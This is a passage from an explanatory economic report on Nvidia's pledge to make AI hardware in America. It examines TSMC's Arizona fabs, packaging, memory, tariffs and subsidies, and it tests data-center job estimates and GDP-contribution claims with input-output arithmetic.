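Nvidia is also competing with Apple and AMD for this capacity. At the December 4 groundbreaking, Apple's Tim Cook called his company TSMC Arizona's first and largest customer, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Phoenix in 2026. AMD plans to make server processors there on the 2-nanometer process. TSMC's first four American factories already have buyers for their full capacity, according to press reports collected in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly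 Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026). A larger Arizona site therefore won't automatically mean more American-made Nvidia processors.

TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. TSMC expects 6,000 direct jobs from its first three factories there. That target looks reachable, since the company already employs a little over half that number with only one of the three in production. TSMC forecasts more than 18,000 employees for the full site, but that depends on factories without opening dates.

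Taiwan remains the main source of advanced chips. Even when all of TSMC's announced Arizona factories are built, they should hold only about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips. TSMC is also adding 3-nanometer capacity in Taiwan. One new factory in Tainan should reach volume production in the first half of 2027, according to TrendForce (2026), and another should start in the first half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026).

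### Packaging and memory

A finished wafer from Phoenix needs further work, including advanced packaging, before its chips can go into a computer. In June 2025, TrendForce reported that the first Arizona chips had gone to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Nvidia still appeared to need packaging in Taiwan at the end of 2026, because neither of the Arizona plants that might replace it was ready.

One of these is Amkor's campus in Peoria, northwest of Phoenix. When Amkor broke ground there in October 2025, it expected to finish the first building in mid-2027 and begin production in early 2028. In December 2026, IT Home still described the campus as a plan, with more than 3,500 employees expected over two phases. An online encyclopedia entry, *TSMC Arizona*, says Apple's Phoenix chips already go to an Amkor packaging facility in Peoria. Given Amkor's timetable, the entry probably describes the plan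 rather than current operations.

TSMC is building the other plant itself. GeekRadar reports that TSMC began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging factory in 2026 but has not said which lines will handle which chips, or when. TrendForce had earlier said TSMC was fast-tracking the plant.

Nvidia's own spending in this area is split between the United States and Asia. In agreements from July and October 2026, it agreed to support Amkor with nearly $3 billion for Arizona and South Korea. The money includes prepayments, which give Amkor cash for construction before it delivers anything. The July agreement, for Arizona, was worth $1.5 billion, so the October one was about as large, and presumably a good part of it is for South Korea.

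The other packaging and substrate commitments in the November release are all for factories in Asia:

- SPIL will expand advanced packaging in Taiwan with multibillion-dollar funding from Nvidia. The new lines will also make interposers, the finely wired layers that connect processors to memory.
- Kinsus will add substrate capacity in Taoyuan, Taiwan.
- Samsung Electro-Mechanics will improve its substrate factories, in a collaboration that covers Sejong and Busan in South Korea.

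Nvidia evidently expects to need a lot of Taiwanese packaging for the rest of the decade. In April 2025 it named SPIL as a partner for packaging in Arizona. By November 2026 it was paying SPIL to build capacity in Taiwan. That capacity should arrive by mid-2029, at about the time the original pledge runs out.

This is consistent with the pledge, because Nvidia never promised to move all its production. It wants more capacity wherever suppliers can add it, and the quickest way is often to extend a factory that already has trained staff. A new site in Peoria has to compete with decades of experience elsewhere. Nvidia wrote in November that SPIL and King Yuan Electronics, a Taiwanese testing company, were assembling and testing its chips more than two decades ago.

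Memory is even further from being made in the United States. SK Hynix and Samsung make their high-bandwidth memory in South Korea. Micron, the only American producer, makes most of its own in Taiwan and Japan. Micron has a working memory factory in Virginia, but it specializes in long-lived products for uses like cars and industrial equipment.

Micron's larger American projects will take years. In December 2025 it expected the first wafers from its new Idaho factory in mid-2027, and its New York site is due around 2030. Its $250 billion plan therefore did not affect where the memory came from in racks shipped in late 2026. SK Hynix plans to package high-bandwidth memory in Indiana from 2028, presumably using memory chips from South Korea at first.

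### Assembly in Texas

Assembly has moved to the United States faster than the earlier production steps, apart from TSMC's first factory. By December 2026, Wistron's plant in Fort Worth was making advanced computing systems with more than 500 employees. That broadly fits the April 2025 timetable, but Nvidia has not published the plant's monthly output, so it is hard to judge how far production has increased.

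Foxconn's position in Houston is less clear. IT Home gives neither a staff figure nor a start date for the new production there. The containers holding Vera Rubin systems should arrive in early 2027, according to 财联社's *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元 预计2027年初交付* (2026). Ian Buck gave reporters a production rate of nearly 500 Vera Rubin racks a month, but Takahashi reports it in the future tense, so it is probably Foxconn's target capacity.

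Buck's rate is still the only production figure available for any of these sites, and it allows a rough check on the pledge. Nearly 500 racks a month is about 6,000 a year. Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimates put a rack of the late Blackwell generation at roughly $4 million:

6,000 racks × $4 million = $24 billion a year

At that rate, the Houston factory would need almost 21 years to produce $500 billion of racks. If it ran at full speed from December 2026 until April 2029, it would build about 14,000 racks worth $56 billion, or 11% of the pledge. Building all $500 billion in that time would take about nine factories of the same size.

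This is a rough estimate. A Vera Rubin rack may cost more than its predecessor, though even at $8 million Houston's output would be only $48 billion a year. Foxconn could also expand the plant. Wistron is already producing at another site, and systems built since April 2025 presumably count toward the total. But the other factories would have to be very large, or Nvidia would have to count much more than racks, for the total to come near $500 billion by 2029.

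Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the October quarter, or about $430 billion a year at that rate. The Houston factory is big by most standards, but its $24 billion would be between 5% and 6% of that.

### Why a $4 million rack adds much less than $4 million

The $24 billion is the price of the finished racks, and only a little of it is value added in Houston. A factory's value added is what it sells minus what it buys from other companies, and the difference covers its wages, equipment and profit.

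Suppose Foxconn received $3.6 million of parts for each rack and the finished rack was worth $4 million. The value added in Texas would be $400,000 a rack, or $2.4 billion a year. The assumed 10% share may be too high. Foxconn's overall gross margin has usually been around 6%, although gross margin leaves out factory wages, which are part of value added.

If Nvidia received the full $4 million for a rack and earned its usual gross margin of about 75%, it would keep $3 million for research, running costs, taxes and profit. The remaining $1 million would go to TSMC, the memory makers, Foxconn and other suppliers. So the largest American share of a rack is probably Nvidia's own, and Nvidia would earn it whether Foxconn assembled the rack in Houston or in Taiwan. Moving assembly to Houston adds only Foxconn's share to the American total, plus whatever Foxconn buys from nearby suppliers.

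The distinction also affects how Nvidia could add up its $500 billion. If it counted a processor when TSMC sold it and then counted the finished rack containing it, it would count the chip twice. Counting only the value each factory added would avoid this but give a much smaller total. Economists have to make a similar correction for imported parts when they calculate what data centers contribute to GDP.

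### Tariffs, the Taiwan agreement and subsidies

The federal government has tried to bring chip production to the United States with tariffs and funding. The tariffs affect Nvidia's main business less than they might appear to. On April 11, 2025, three days before the pledge, the Trump administration exempted computers and chips from its broad "reciprocal" tariffs while it prepared separate ones for semiconductors. In January 2026, Trump put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced processors under a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds.

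This tariff exempts chips for American data centers, research and startups, among other uses. It mainly affects advanced chips that pass through the United States on their way to other countries. A cloud company that imports racks for its own American data center would owe nothing, so the tariff gives Nvidia little direct reason to build those racks in Texas.

The threat of further tariffs probably matters more. The January order left open the possibility of a broader chip tariff, with relief for companies that invest in American production. A factory takes years to build, so a supplier that fears a tariff in 2028 has to start building well before then.

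The trade agreement between the United States and Taiwan, also from January 2026, sets terms for that kind of relief. While a Taiwanese company is building chip capacity in the United States, it can import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying the national security tariffs. Once the factory is complete, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. TSMC therefore benefits from starting new factories as well as from running them. In return, Taiwanese companies agreed to invest at least $250 billion in the United States.

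The rest of the policy is subsidies. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, TSMC received $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loan guarantees, according to *TSMC Arizona*. The grants were about a tenth of the $65 billion that TSMC then planned to spend on three factories, and are 2.5% of the $265 billion it plans to spend now.

The tax credit for chip factories could be worth far more than the grants. In 2025 Congress raised it from 25% to 35% of qualifying investment. If half of TSMC's $265 billion qualified, the credit would be about $46 billion, seven times the grants. The CHIPS Act, which created the credit, requires companies to begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify. TSMC broke ground on its fifth factory on December 4, less than four weeks before the deadline, and the deadline may have influenced the timing.

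The credit covers chip fabrication and packaging but not the assembly of computers. Foxconn and Wistron get much less federal help than TSMC, yet their part of the work could move quickly because an assembly plant is simpler to build than a chip factory. They also benefit from being near American customers, because a rack weighs more than a ton and is full of delicate connections, which makes it easier to ship a short distance.

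### Higher costs and scarce workers

TSMC's first Arizona factory opened late. An early TechPowerUp report attributed the delay to labor shortages during the pandemic and estimated that the factory would take at least two and a half years to build and equip, compared with TSMC's usual two years in Asia. In 2023 TSMC said it could not find enough skilled workers to install its equipment, postponed production to 2025 and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Production began in late 2024, ahead of the revised date but well after the original one.

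The Phoenix factory has done better since. According to the city, the factory's yields, the share of chips that work, are comparable to those in Taiwan. Chen reported in July 2026 that the factory was contributing to TSMC's profits. This is fairly good evidence that American workers can run an advanced chip factory, but not that they can run one as cheaply as workers in Taiwan.

Customers pay part of the extra cost of making chips in the United States. TrendForce reported in 2025 that TSMC could raise prices at its American factories by more than 10%, compared with 3% to 5% for wafers generally. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said that year that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than similar ones from Taiwan, but argued that a more resilient supply chain was worth it. Nvidia can probably afford the premium more easily than most companies, especially assemblers with thin margins,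 because it keeps about three quarters of its revenue after direct production costs.

Nvidia's answer to the shortage of workers is automation. At GTC DC, Rev Lebaredian, a vice president who works on simulation and robotics, said that American manufacturers had 3.8 million unfilled jobs and that robots could help fill the gap, according to 권서아. The number looks wrong, since official counts of open manufacturing jobs have been closer to half a million. It matches a 2024 estimate by Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute of how many workers manufacturers might need over ten years. They expected about half of those workers to be hard to find.

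TSMC ran into the shortage of specialists in 2023, when it was looking for people who could install unfamiliar machines. Nvidia's robots may eventually help with the shortage, but they would not have solved TSMC's problem.

### Would the factories have come anyway?

The Trump administration takes much of the credit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes TSMC's July expansion to the trade agreement with Taiwan. The White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026) credits the president in its title. At the December groundbreaking, Trump put the investment at $365 billion. TSMC corrected this to $265 billion and said there was no new commitment.

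TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, usually gives customer demand as the reason instead. In January 2026 he said that American customers had urged the company to speed up, and he moved production at the second factory forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan. He gave the same reason for the July expansion, according to *Chip giant TSMC to pour ‘largest’ $100B more into US* (Vartabedian, 2026). The reports that the American factories are fully booked support his explanation.

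Demand helps explain why TSMC is building more factories, but it is a weaker explanation for building them in Arizona. To serve the same customers, the company is also adding 3-nanometer capacity in Tainan, where it has experienced staff and lower costs. Subsidies and tariff relief may make up for Arizona's disadvantages, and so may customers' wish for a source outside Taiwan in case of a war or an earthquake. That wish would exist under any president, though tariffs may strengthen it.

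The timing also suggests that policy influenced TSMC's investments. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020, during Trump's first term and two years before the CHIPS Act passed. It committed to a third factory in 2024, when the Biden administration announced its grants. In 2025 it pledged another $100 billion at an event with Trump, who was threatening heavy tariffs on chips, and it pledged the latest $100 billion six months after the trade agreement. This isn't proof, since a company might time its announcements to please whoever is in office, but policy probably had some influence on four rounds of investment over six years.

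Policy probably had a large effect on where TSMC built and a smaller effect on how fast. More than one administration deserves credit. The factory that made the first American Blackwell wafer was in volume production before Trump returned to office, while most of the later expansion came under his second administration and has not yet produced a chip.

Nvidia's role is clearer in Amkor's case. The federal government offered up to $407 million in grants for the Peoria campus, and Nvidia promised Amkor $1.5 billion in advance payments for Arizona. Amkor broke ground before its July agreement with Nvidia, so Nvidia's money probably made the project larger or faster. It may not have been the reason Amkor chose Arizona, where TSMC's wafers would come from a factory less than an hour away.

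## Where the job numbers come from

Nvidia's three national job figures are estimates, not payroll counts: 300,000 jobs in manufacturing, 5.5 million supported by data centers, and one million net new since mid-2023. Economists calculate figures like these using models of how money moves from a data center's owner to its suppliers, and then to the shops where the suppliers' workers spend their pay.

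Some of the three job figures are much easier to check than others. The 5.5 million figure matches one in a consulting report that explains its method in detail. The 300,000 figure comes from the Stanford brief, but Nvidia's release gives only the result. The one million figure has no visible source, because Takahashi's account of Ian Buck's briefing doesn't name a study or method.

### The 5.5 million jobs that data centers support

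Buck's figure very probably comes from PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026). PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, prepared the report in May for the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association. The report's total for 2024 is 5,495,100 jobs. If that is the source, "over 5.5 million" is slightly too high, and the figure is for two years earlier.

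| Kind of job | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, in the data center industry | 1,004,780 | 1,005,080 |
| Indirect and induced, from running data centers | 2,609,390 | 2,778,900 |
| Indirect and induced, from building and equipping them | 1,100,110 | 1,711,120 |
| Total | 4,714,280 | 5,495,100 |

Direct jobs are those in the industry itself. PwC excludes builders, utilities and equipment makers, but includes some IT firms outside the official industry category if they keep data center services running. Labor income averages about $164,000 per direct job, so many of these workers are presumably IT professionals in ordinary offices. Indirect jobs are at suppliers, and induced jobs are at the businesses where direct and indirect workers spend their pay.

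Direct jobs rose by only 300 in a year, while the total rose by about 781,000. Nearly four fifths of that increase came from capital spending on buildings and equipment, so most of the growth depends on companies continuing to build.

Buck used the figure in a briefing about reindustrializing America, but few of the jobs are industrial. PwC puts 56.3% of the indirect and induced jobs in services, 10.8% in finance and real estate and 9.9% in wholesale trade. Manufacturing accounts for 4.5%, or about 202,000 jobs, and construction for 3.7%, or about 166,000.

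PwC also calculates that each direct job supports 4.5 others. This is the ratio of jobs elsewhere in the economy to jobs in the industry, and the jobs elsewhere include all the workers who build and equip new data centers. Without capital spending, the ratio is 2.8. It doesn't predict that a data center with 100 staff will bring 450 more jobs to the economy, because the two totals don't rise in proportion. Between 2023 and 2024, the industry added 300 jobs while the estimate of jobs elsewhere rose by 780,520.

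PwC uses "supported" to mean existing activity connected to data centers, "not activity newly created or guaranteed in future periods". Buck's claim that data centers support 5.5 million jobs therefore represents the report fairly.

### How an input-output model turns spending into jobs

PwC used an input-output model, a method that the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The model is built around a table of what each industry buys from every other industry to produce a dollar of output. PwC's version, a commercial system called IMPLAN, draws on the federal government's national accounts.

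To see how the method works, suppose a company spends $100 million on a data center. The cost shares below are roughly those in *The Data Center Pause We Need* (Bernstein and Bloom, 2026), an essay by an economist and a former federal official who want more data center equipment made in America. The other numbers are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

1. Divide the spending by type. Chips and servers take about 60% of the cost, or $60 million. The facility takes the other $40 million, of which a little under half is labor. Call it $20 million for labor and $20 million for materials and equipment such as steel, transformers and chillers.
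2. Remove the imports. The United States imports well over 95% of its servers, so assume that only $2 million of the $60 million stays in the country. Assume that half of the facility's materials are American, or $10 million. With the labor, American producers and workers receive $32 million.
3. Turn the remaining money into direct jobs. If a construction worker costs $125,000 a year including benefits, $20 million pays for 160 years of work. If a factory sells $500,000 of goods a year for each worker, the $12 million of American goods takes another 24. The direct total is 184.
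4. Add the suppliers. If a factory spends 40 cents of every dollar of sales on parts and services from other American firms, and those firms do the same, $12 million of orders leads to $4.8 million of sales at suppliers, then $1.9 million at their suppliers, and so on. The rounds add up to $8 million. At $400,000 of sales per worker, that makes 20 indirect jobs.
5. Add household spending. The construction workers earn $20 million, and workers at the factories and suppliers earn perhaps $5 million. If they spend 80% of this on American goods and services, other businesses receive $20 million. At $200,000 of sales per worker, that makes 100 induced jobs.

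The total is 304 jobs, measured in job-years. A job-year is one person working for one year, so a two-year project would support 152 people at a time. Dividing 304 by the 184 direct jobs gives a multiplier of about 1.65.

The fourth step is the core of the method. Instead of adding the rounds one by one, an economist can divide the first order by one minus the share that firms spend on American inputs: 12 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 20. That is the original $12 million plus the $8 million at suppliers. A full model does the same for hundreds of industries at once:

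x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

Here f is the list of initial purchases from each industry, A is the table of what industries buy from each other per dollar of output, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. The result, x, is the total output each industry must produce. Dividing each industry's output by its output per worker gives its number of jobs.

The domestic share matters a great deal for AI data centers because America mostly imports the most expensive items. The table repeats the example with different shares. In the middle row, American producers supply a third of the value of the servers, and in the last row they supply everything. The last row is off by one because of rounding.

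| American share of the $100 million | Direct | Indirect | Induced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 184 | 20 | 100 | 304 |
| 50% | 220 | 50 | 130 | 400 |
| 100% | 320 | 133 | 213 | 667 |

Ignoring imports would more than double the job estimate compared with assuming a 32% domestic share. The 32% figure seems about right for now. Joseph Briggs, who leads global economics research at Goldman Sachs, estimates that roughly two-thirds of data center investment goes to imported chips and computing equipment, according to Construction Owners, a trade publication. The example leaves out Nvidia's profit margin, which is American income but pays for comparatively few workers.

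The multiplier matters about as much. AGC, the national association of building contractors, cites a job multiplier of 2.27 from a study of an Ohio data center. That would turn the 184 direct jobs in the example into 418 total jobs instead of 304. PwC's multiplier for data center operations, 3.8, would give 699. But it would be wrong to use it here, because operating staff are highly paid and their spending supports more jobs elsewhere than construction workers' spending does. Someone who saw only the final number could not tell that the wrong multiplier had been used.

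### Whether 300,000 manufacturing jobs is plausible

Judging by the web address Nvidia links to, the Stanford brief's title is roughly *AI data centers: hidden driver of US jobs risks becoming missed opportunity*. The title ends with a warning, but Nvidia presents the 300,000 figure only as good news. Its release omits the brief's assumptions and range, so the figure needs an independent check.

The worked example allows a rough estimate of manufacturing jobs. It has 24 direct manufacturing jobs for every $100 million, and up to 44 if all the suppliers are manufacturers too. Buck put 2026 investment in the sector at $600 billion, 6,000 times as much. Scaling up gives between 144,000 and 264,000 manufacturing jobs, somewhat below Nvidia's figure.

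A modest change in the assumptions closes the gap. If three quarters of the facility's materials were American instead of half, the range would be about 204,000 to 374,000. The American share is uncertain. Bernstein and Bloom write that domestic content varies sharply between categories, and that even cooling equipment with a "Made in USA" label typically has 30% to 60% imported content.

PwC's estimate is consistent with this. It counts 202,000 manufacturing jobs in 2024, which would have to grow by about half to reach 300,000. Spending has grown faster, with Van Nieuwerburgh's total for the five largest companies roughly doubling from 2025 to 2026 alone. PwC's figure also includes manufacturing jobs that depend on running data centers. The 300,000 should exclude those jobs because it covers only investment, so the two figures are not quite comparable.

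Rising prices are one reason to expect fewer jobs than the spending suggests. Four Federal Reserve economists, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that prices had climbed for direct inputs to data centers, such as memory chips. When a company pays more for the same chip, its spending rises but nobody has to make anything extra, so estimating jobs in proportion to spending gives too high a number.

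The 300,000 figure looks like a reasonable estimate of the manufacturing work connected to one year of data center investment, and it is lower than some other estimates.

### Other estimates, per million dollars

The best-known recent estimate for a single site comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026) estimates that a mid-sized data center supports more than 5,200 jobs a year during two years of construction. Once open, a typical 50-megawatt center supports 740 jobs a year across the state for 20 years. The headline construction figure is about seven times the long-term one, although the 740 jobs add up to more total work over 20 years than construction does.

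The Chamber used REMI PI+, a more elaborate model than the one PwC used. It combines an input-output table with equations for wages, prices and migration, so a boom can raise pay or draw in workers. The Chamber estimates that the state's labor force grows by 750 people alongside the 740 jobs, which suggests that most of the workers moved to Texas, stayed instead of leaving, or started looking for work. That may be good for Texas, but workers who moved from another state are not a gain for the country as a whole.

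A 2025 study produced a much bolder estimate. The ALFA Institute, former House Speaker Kevin McCarthy's technology policy group, commissioned it from the consulting firm Capital Policy Analytics. *Data center investment could create half a million jobs, report says* (Chalfant, 2025) reports the consultants' estimate that $100 billion of data center construction over five years would create 500,000 direct and indirect jobs, most of them in manufacturing.

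That last claim is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. More than 250,000 manufacturing jobs from $100 billion would be over 2.5 jobs per million dollars, at least five times the rate that Nvidia's figure of 300,000 implies. PwC found that manufacturing was a small part of the total, and in the worked example it accounts for at most 44 of 304 jobs. The consultants may have treated the servers as American-made.

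Their other figures are odd too. They expect $100 billion of spending to raise GDP by $140 billion. If two-thirds of the money went abroad, each dollar that stayed would have to generate more than four dollars of GDP. They also expect only $800 million in extra tax revenue, about 0.6% of the added GDP, while PwC's tax estimate is 22% of the GDP it attributes to data centers. Either the $800 million covers only a few kinds of tax or one of the numbers is wrong.

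CCIA, the technology industry's trade association, made a lower estimate of jobs while arguing against a chip tariff. Its *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) estimated that a 25% tariff would raise the cost of building a data center by 15.6%. CCIA expected companies to cancel, delay or relocate a fifth of their planned projects, worth about $90 billion a year, which would put 243,000 jobs at risk.

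CCIA also counts each dollar of lost investment as a dollar of lost GDP, which would be right only if the US imported none of the equipment. But CCIA's own figures suggest that most of the money goes to imports, because a 25% tariff adds 15.6% to the total cost only if it applies to about 62% of that cost.

AGC's *Data Centers* attributes nearly 9,700 construction jobs and $2.4 billion of economic output to the Ohio project. In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, the legislature's research commission estimated that the industry contributes nearly 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion in output a year.

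The Chamber's release gives no construction cost, so the table uses Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates of $41 million per megawatt for a complete AI campus and $13 million without the computers. The table uses Buck's $600 billion for Nvidia's figure, though the investment total in the Stanford brief may be different.

| Estimate | Jobs | Divided by | Jobs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, manufacturing only | 300,000 | $600 billion of investment | 0.5 |
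| CCIA | 243,000 | $90 billion of investment | 2.7 |
| Ohio project | 9,700 | $2.4 billion of output | 4.0 |
| ALFA Institute | 500,000 | $100 billion of investment | 5.0 |
| Chamber, with computers | 10,400 job-years | $2.05 billion of investment | 5.1 |
| PwC | 5,495,100 | $927 billion of GDP | 5.9 |
| Virginia | 74,000 | $9.1 billion of output | 8.1 |
| Chamber, without computers | 10,400 job-years | $0.65 billion of investment | 16.0 |

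Much of the spread comes from what the jobs are divided by. Leaving out the cost of the computers triples the Chamber's jobs per million dollars, for the same project and number of workers. Dividing by GDP instead of investment also raises the result, because spending on imports counts as investment but adds nothing to GDP. In the worked example, 304 jobs come to 3.0 per million dollars of investment. The project adds at most $52 million to American GDP, so the same jobs come to nearly 6 per million dollars of GDP, about the same as PwC's figure.

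The studies also count time differently. A job that lasts five years can appear as one job or as five job-years. Chalfant's article doesn't make clear which measure the ALFA study used. If the 500,000 are job-years, the investment would support only 100,000 people at any one time.

Who sponsored the estimates explains less of the difference between them than one might expect. Business groups, which had an interest in large numbers, commissioned or published most of them. But Virginia's legislature, which has to weigh the benefits of tax breaks against their cost, had less reason to exaggerate, and its estimate of jobs per dollar is among the highest. Sponsors' interests show more in which number they put in the headline, as when the Chamber put 5,200 jobs in its title rather than 740.

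### Why the models count gross jobs

A more basic limit of all the input-output estimates is that they don't account for what the workers would otherwise be doing. An electrician who leaves a hospital project for a data center adds one job to the total, just as a previously unemployed electrician would, because the method doesn't subtract the hospital project's loss of a worker.

PwC lists the underlying assumptions in an appendix: industries always use the same mix of inputs, twice the spending creates twice the jobs, prices never change, and suppliers never run out of workers or materials. These assumptions are reasonable for a small project in a country with many unemployed people, but much less so for hundreds of billions of dollars of spending in a single year.

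In 2026 the economy had little slack. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, writes in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that data center spending arrived when inflation was above the Federal Reserve's target and the Fed already considered the economy to be at full employment. Higher demand then leads to higher interest rates, he writes, which hold back other investment such as housing. Some of the jobs that data centers support therefore replace jobs that builders would have had elsewhere.

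In March 2026, hourly earnings in construction were 5.0% higher than a year earlier, compared with 3.4% across the private sector, according to AGC. This suggests that contractors were competing for each other's workers, though data centers may not be the main reason. Faster pay growth also benefits workers in a way that a count of jobs doesn't measure.

Jobs can also be double counted across industries, as they can in the suppliers' figures. If every industry commissioned a report like PwC's, the jobs in those reports would add up to far more than the number of people at work.

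Even so, the models are useful to officials, who would miss the electricians, transformer factories and fiber plants if they counted only the staff inside data centers. A college deciding how many technicians to train needs to know how much work there is, whether or not it is new. Jobs that depend on data center spending are also at risk if the spending stops, and PwC's figure of 1.7 million jobs from capital spending is probably more useful as a measure of that risk than as a measure of achievement.

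Evidence from outside the models also supports the supply chain effects. *The big exceptions to the American manufacturing jobs decline*, by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, points to makers of electrical equipment, cooling systems and fiber-optic cable. Data centers ordered more electrical equipment from GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment, in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) finds that local employment rises in places with data centers. The models are most convincing in showing that data centers send work to other businesses, and much weaker on how many more people have jobs as a result.

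### What happened to employment

US manufacturing as a whole lost 68,000 jobs in 2025, according to an outlook for 2026 from SIEPR, the Stanford institute that also published the brief behind the 300,000 figure. The decline contrasts with the job growth in Nvidia's account, and it came even though the five largest data center companies spent more than $400 billion that year.

Nvidia's gross figure of 300,000 could still be correct even though total manufacturing employment fell, because other factories may have cut more jobs than the investment added. PwC estimates that manufacturing jobs connected to data centers rose by about 42,500 between 2023 and 2024. If they rose by as much again in 2025, the rest of manufacturing lost roughly 110,000 jobs that year. The loss of 68,000 also covers 2025, while Nvidia's figure concerns investment in 2026, when spending was much higher.

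American manufacturers employ between 12 and 13 million people, so 300,000 jobs would be a little over 2% of that workforce. If those jobs were all new and appeared within a year, they would more than offset the manufacturing jobs lost in 2025, and the increase would be easy to see in national payroll figures. The figures might hardly change if most of the jobs already existed, or if the work replaced other orders at the same factories.

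The effect is clearer in production than in employment. S&P Global found that output from high-tech manufacturers rose nearly 14% in the year to July 2025, while other production outside energy grew barely 1%. But high-tech companies account for only about 3% of American manufacturing, so their growth added about 0.4 percentage points to the total. Chip factories and automated assembly lines can also increase output substantially without many new workers.

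By late 2026, conditions in manufacturing looked somewhat better. Marketplace's *Data center construction continues to support U.S. manufacturing* (2026) reported in November that the sector was holding steady or expanding in several Federal Reserve districts, despite tariffs and high energy costs. Data centers had helped a lot, though they were not the only reason. This is consistent with the models, in which orders spread through the supply chain. But it is evidence about business conditions rather than employment, since a factory can get busier without adding workers.

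Buck's claim of one million net new jobs can't be checked against payroll figures alone, because it depends on a comparison with a hypothetical economy without AI. PwC's report can't be the source of the claim if Buck was using "net new jobs" in the normal sense. The report includes about one million direct jobs, but that number was almost flat from 2023 to 2024. PwC's wider total grew by about 781,000 jobs in that year and could well have grown by more than a million since, but it is a gross figure, which doesn't subtract the jobs lost elsewhere.

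The independent evidence suggests a smaller number. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, judged the labor market effects so far to be "small and somewhat mixed". In Furman's simulation, data center investment and the related stock market gains lower unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, or around half a million people in a labor force of some 170 million. Employment could have risen by more if the boom also drew in people who had not been looking for work. But the simulation covers only demand from investment and rising share prices, so a net figure would also have to subtract any jobs AI has replaced.

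## How much data center investment adds to US growth

Ian Buck also put 2026 investment in the AI sector at $600 billion and credited AI investment with 25% of US economic growth in 2025. The $600 billion figure is plausible. The 25% figure is close to what some economists get when they add up the spending and subtract imports, but it is well above a recent estimate of how much growth the country would have lost if nobody had built the data centers.

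### Where the two figures come from

Buck used both figures at his press briefing and again on December 1, in the keynote he gave in Jensen Huang's place. In Takahashi's account of the briefing, the 25% refers to last year's growth. In the keynote, as 陈 (2026) reports in *黄仁勋缺席华盛顿GTC，英伟达高管力推“14天建成数据中心”*, Buck gave no year for the 25%. He cited it right after the $600 billion for 2026, so listeners could easily have applied both to 2026. Neither account names a source for either number, and Nvidia does not appear to have published one.

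PIMCO, a large bond investor, estimated that AI-related activity contributed roughly half a percentage point to US growth. The economy grew by a little over 2% in 2025, so this is about a quarter of the total and the closest match for the 25% figure. The estimate already accounts for imported equipment. PIMCO estimated that AI added a full percentage point to investment growth, and that GDP could have gained as much if the servers had been made in America. Buck may not have used this estimate, but it shows that a 25% figure can take imports into account.

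陈 describes Buck's $600 billion as investment in the United States, while Takahashi's phrase "in the sector" didn't specify a country. Furman puts American spending on data centers, and on the computers and communications equipment that fill them, at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Some of that would have happened without an AI boom. By his count, spending above the 2015–2022 trend had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $440 billion a year. Buck's figure lies between the two, which is about where a figure for AI alone might be.

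However, $600 billion is a level of spending, and growth depends on how much spending changes from year to year. Suppose companies spend $400 billion one year and $600 billion the next. The extra $200 billion counts toward the second year's growth. If they spend $600 billion again in the third year, the contribution to growth is zero. Spending has to keep rising for the boom to keep adding to growth at the same pace.

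### Why imported servers add nothing to GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces. Statisticians usually measure it by adding up what people, companies and governments buy:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. The first three include spending on foreign goods, so imports are subtracted to take those goods out again. If a cloud company buys a $4 million rack from a factory in Taiwan, investment and imports each rise by $4 million. GDP stays the same, because subtracting the import only cancels the amount already counted in investment.

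The correction is very large for AI equipment. Federal Reserve economists Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) estimate in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* that about 90% of high-tech equipment comes from abroad. They divide imports of this equipment by American business investment in it. The ratio is a little rough because some imported equipment is re-exported, but it is far higher than the ratio for business equipment in general.

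A simple example shows how this affects a claim like Buck's. If GDP rises by $400 billion in a year and spending on data centers rises by $100 billion, dividing the second figure by the first gives 25%. The $100 billion can be split in the same proportions as the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus, with 68% for computing systems and 32% for buildings and power. The 90% import share then applies to the computing systems, and the 10% share that Furman uses for construction applies to the rest.

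| | Extra spending | Imports | Added to US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing systems | $68 billion | $61 billion | $7 billion |
| Buildings and power | $32 billion | $3 billion | $29 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | $64 billion | $36 billion |

Data center investment adds $36 billion to US growth out of $400 billion, or 9%. Most of that comes from the buildings, even though the computers cost twice as much.

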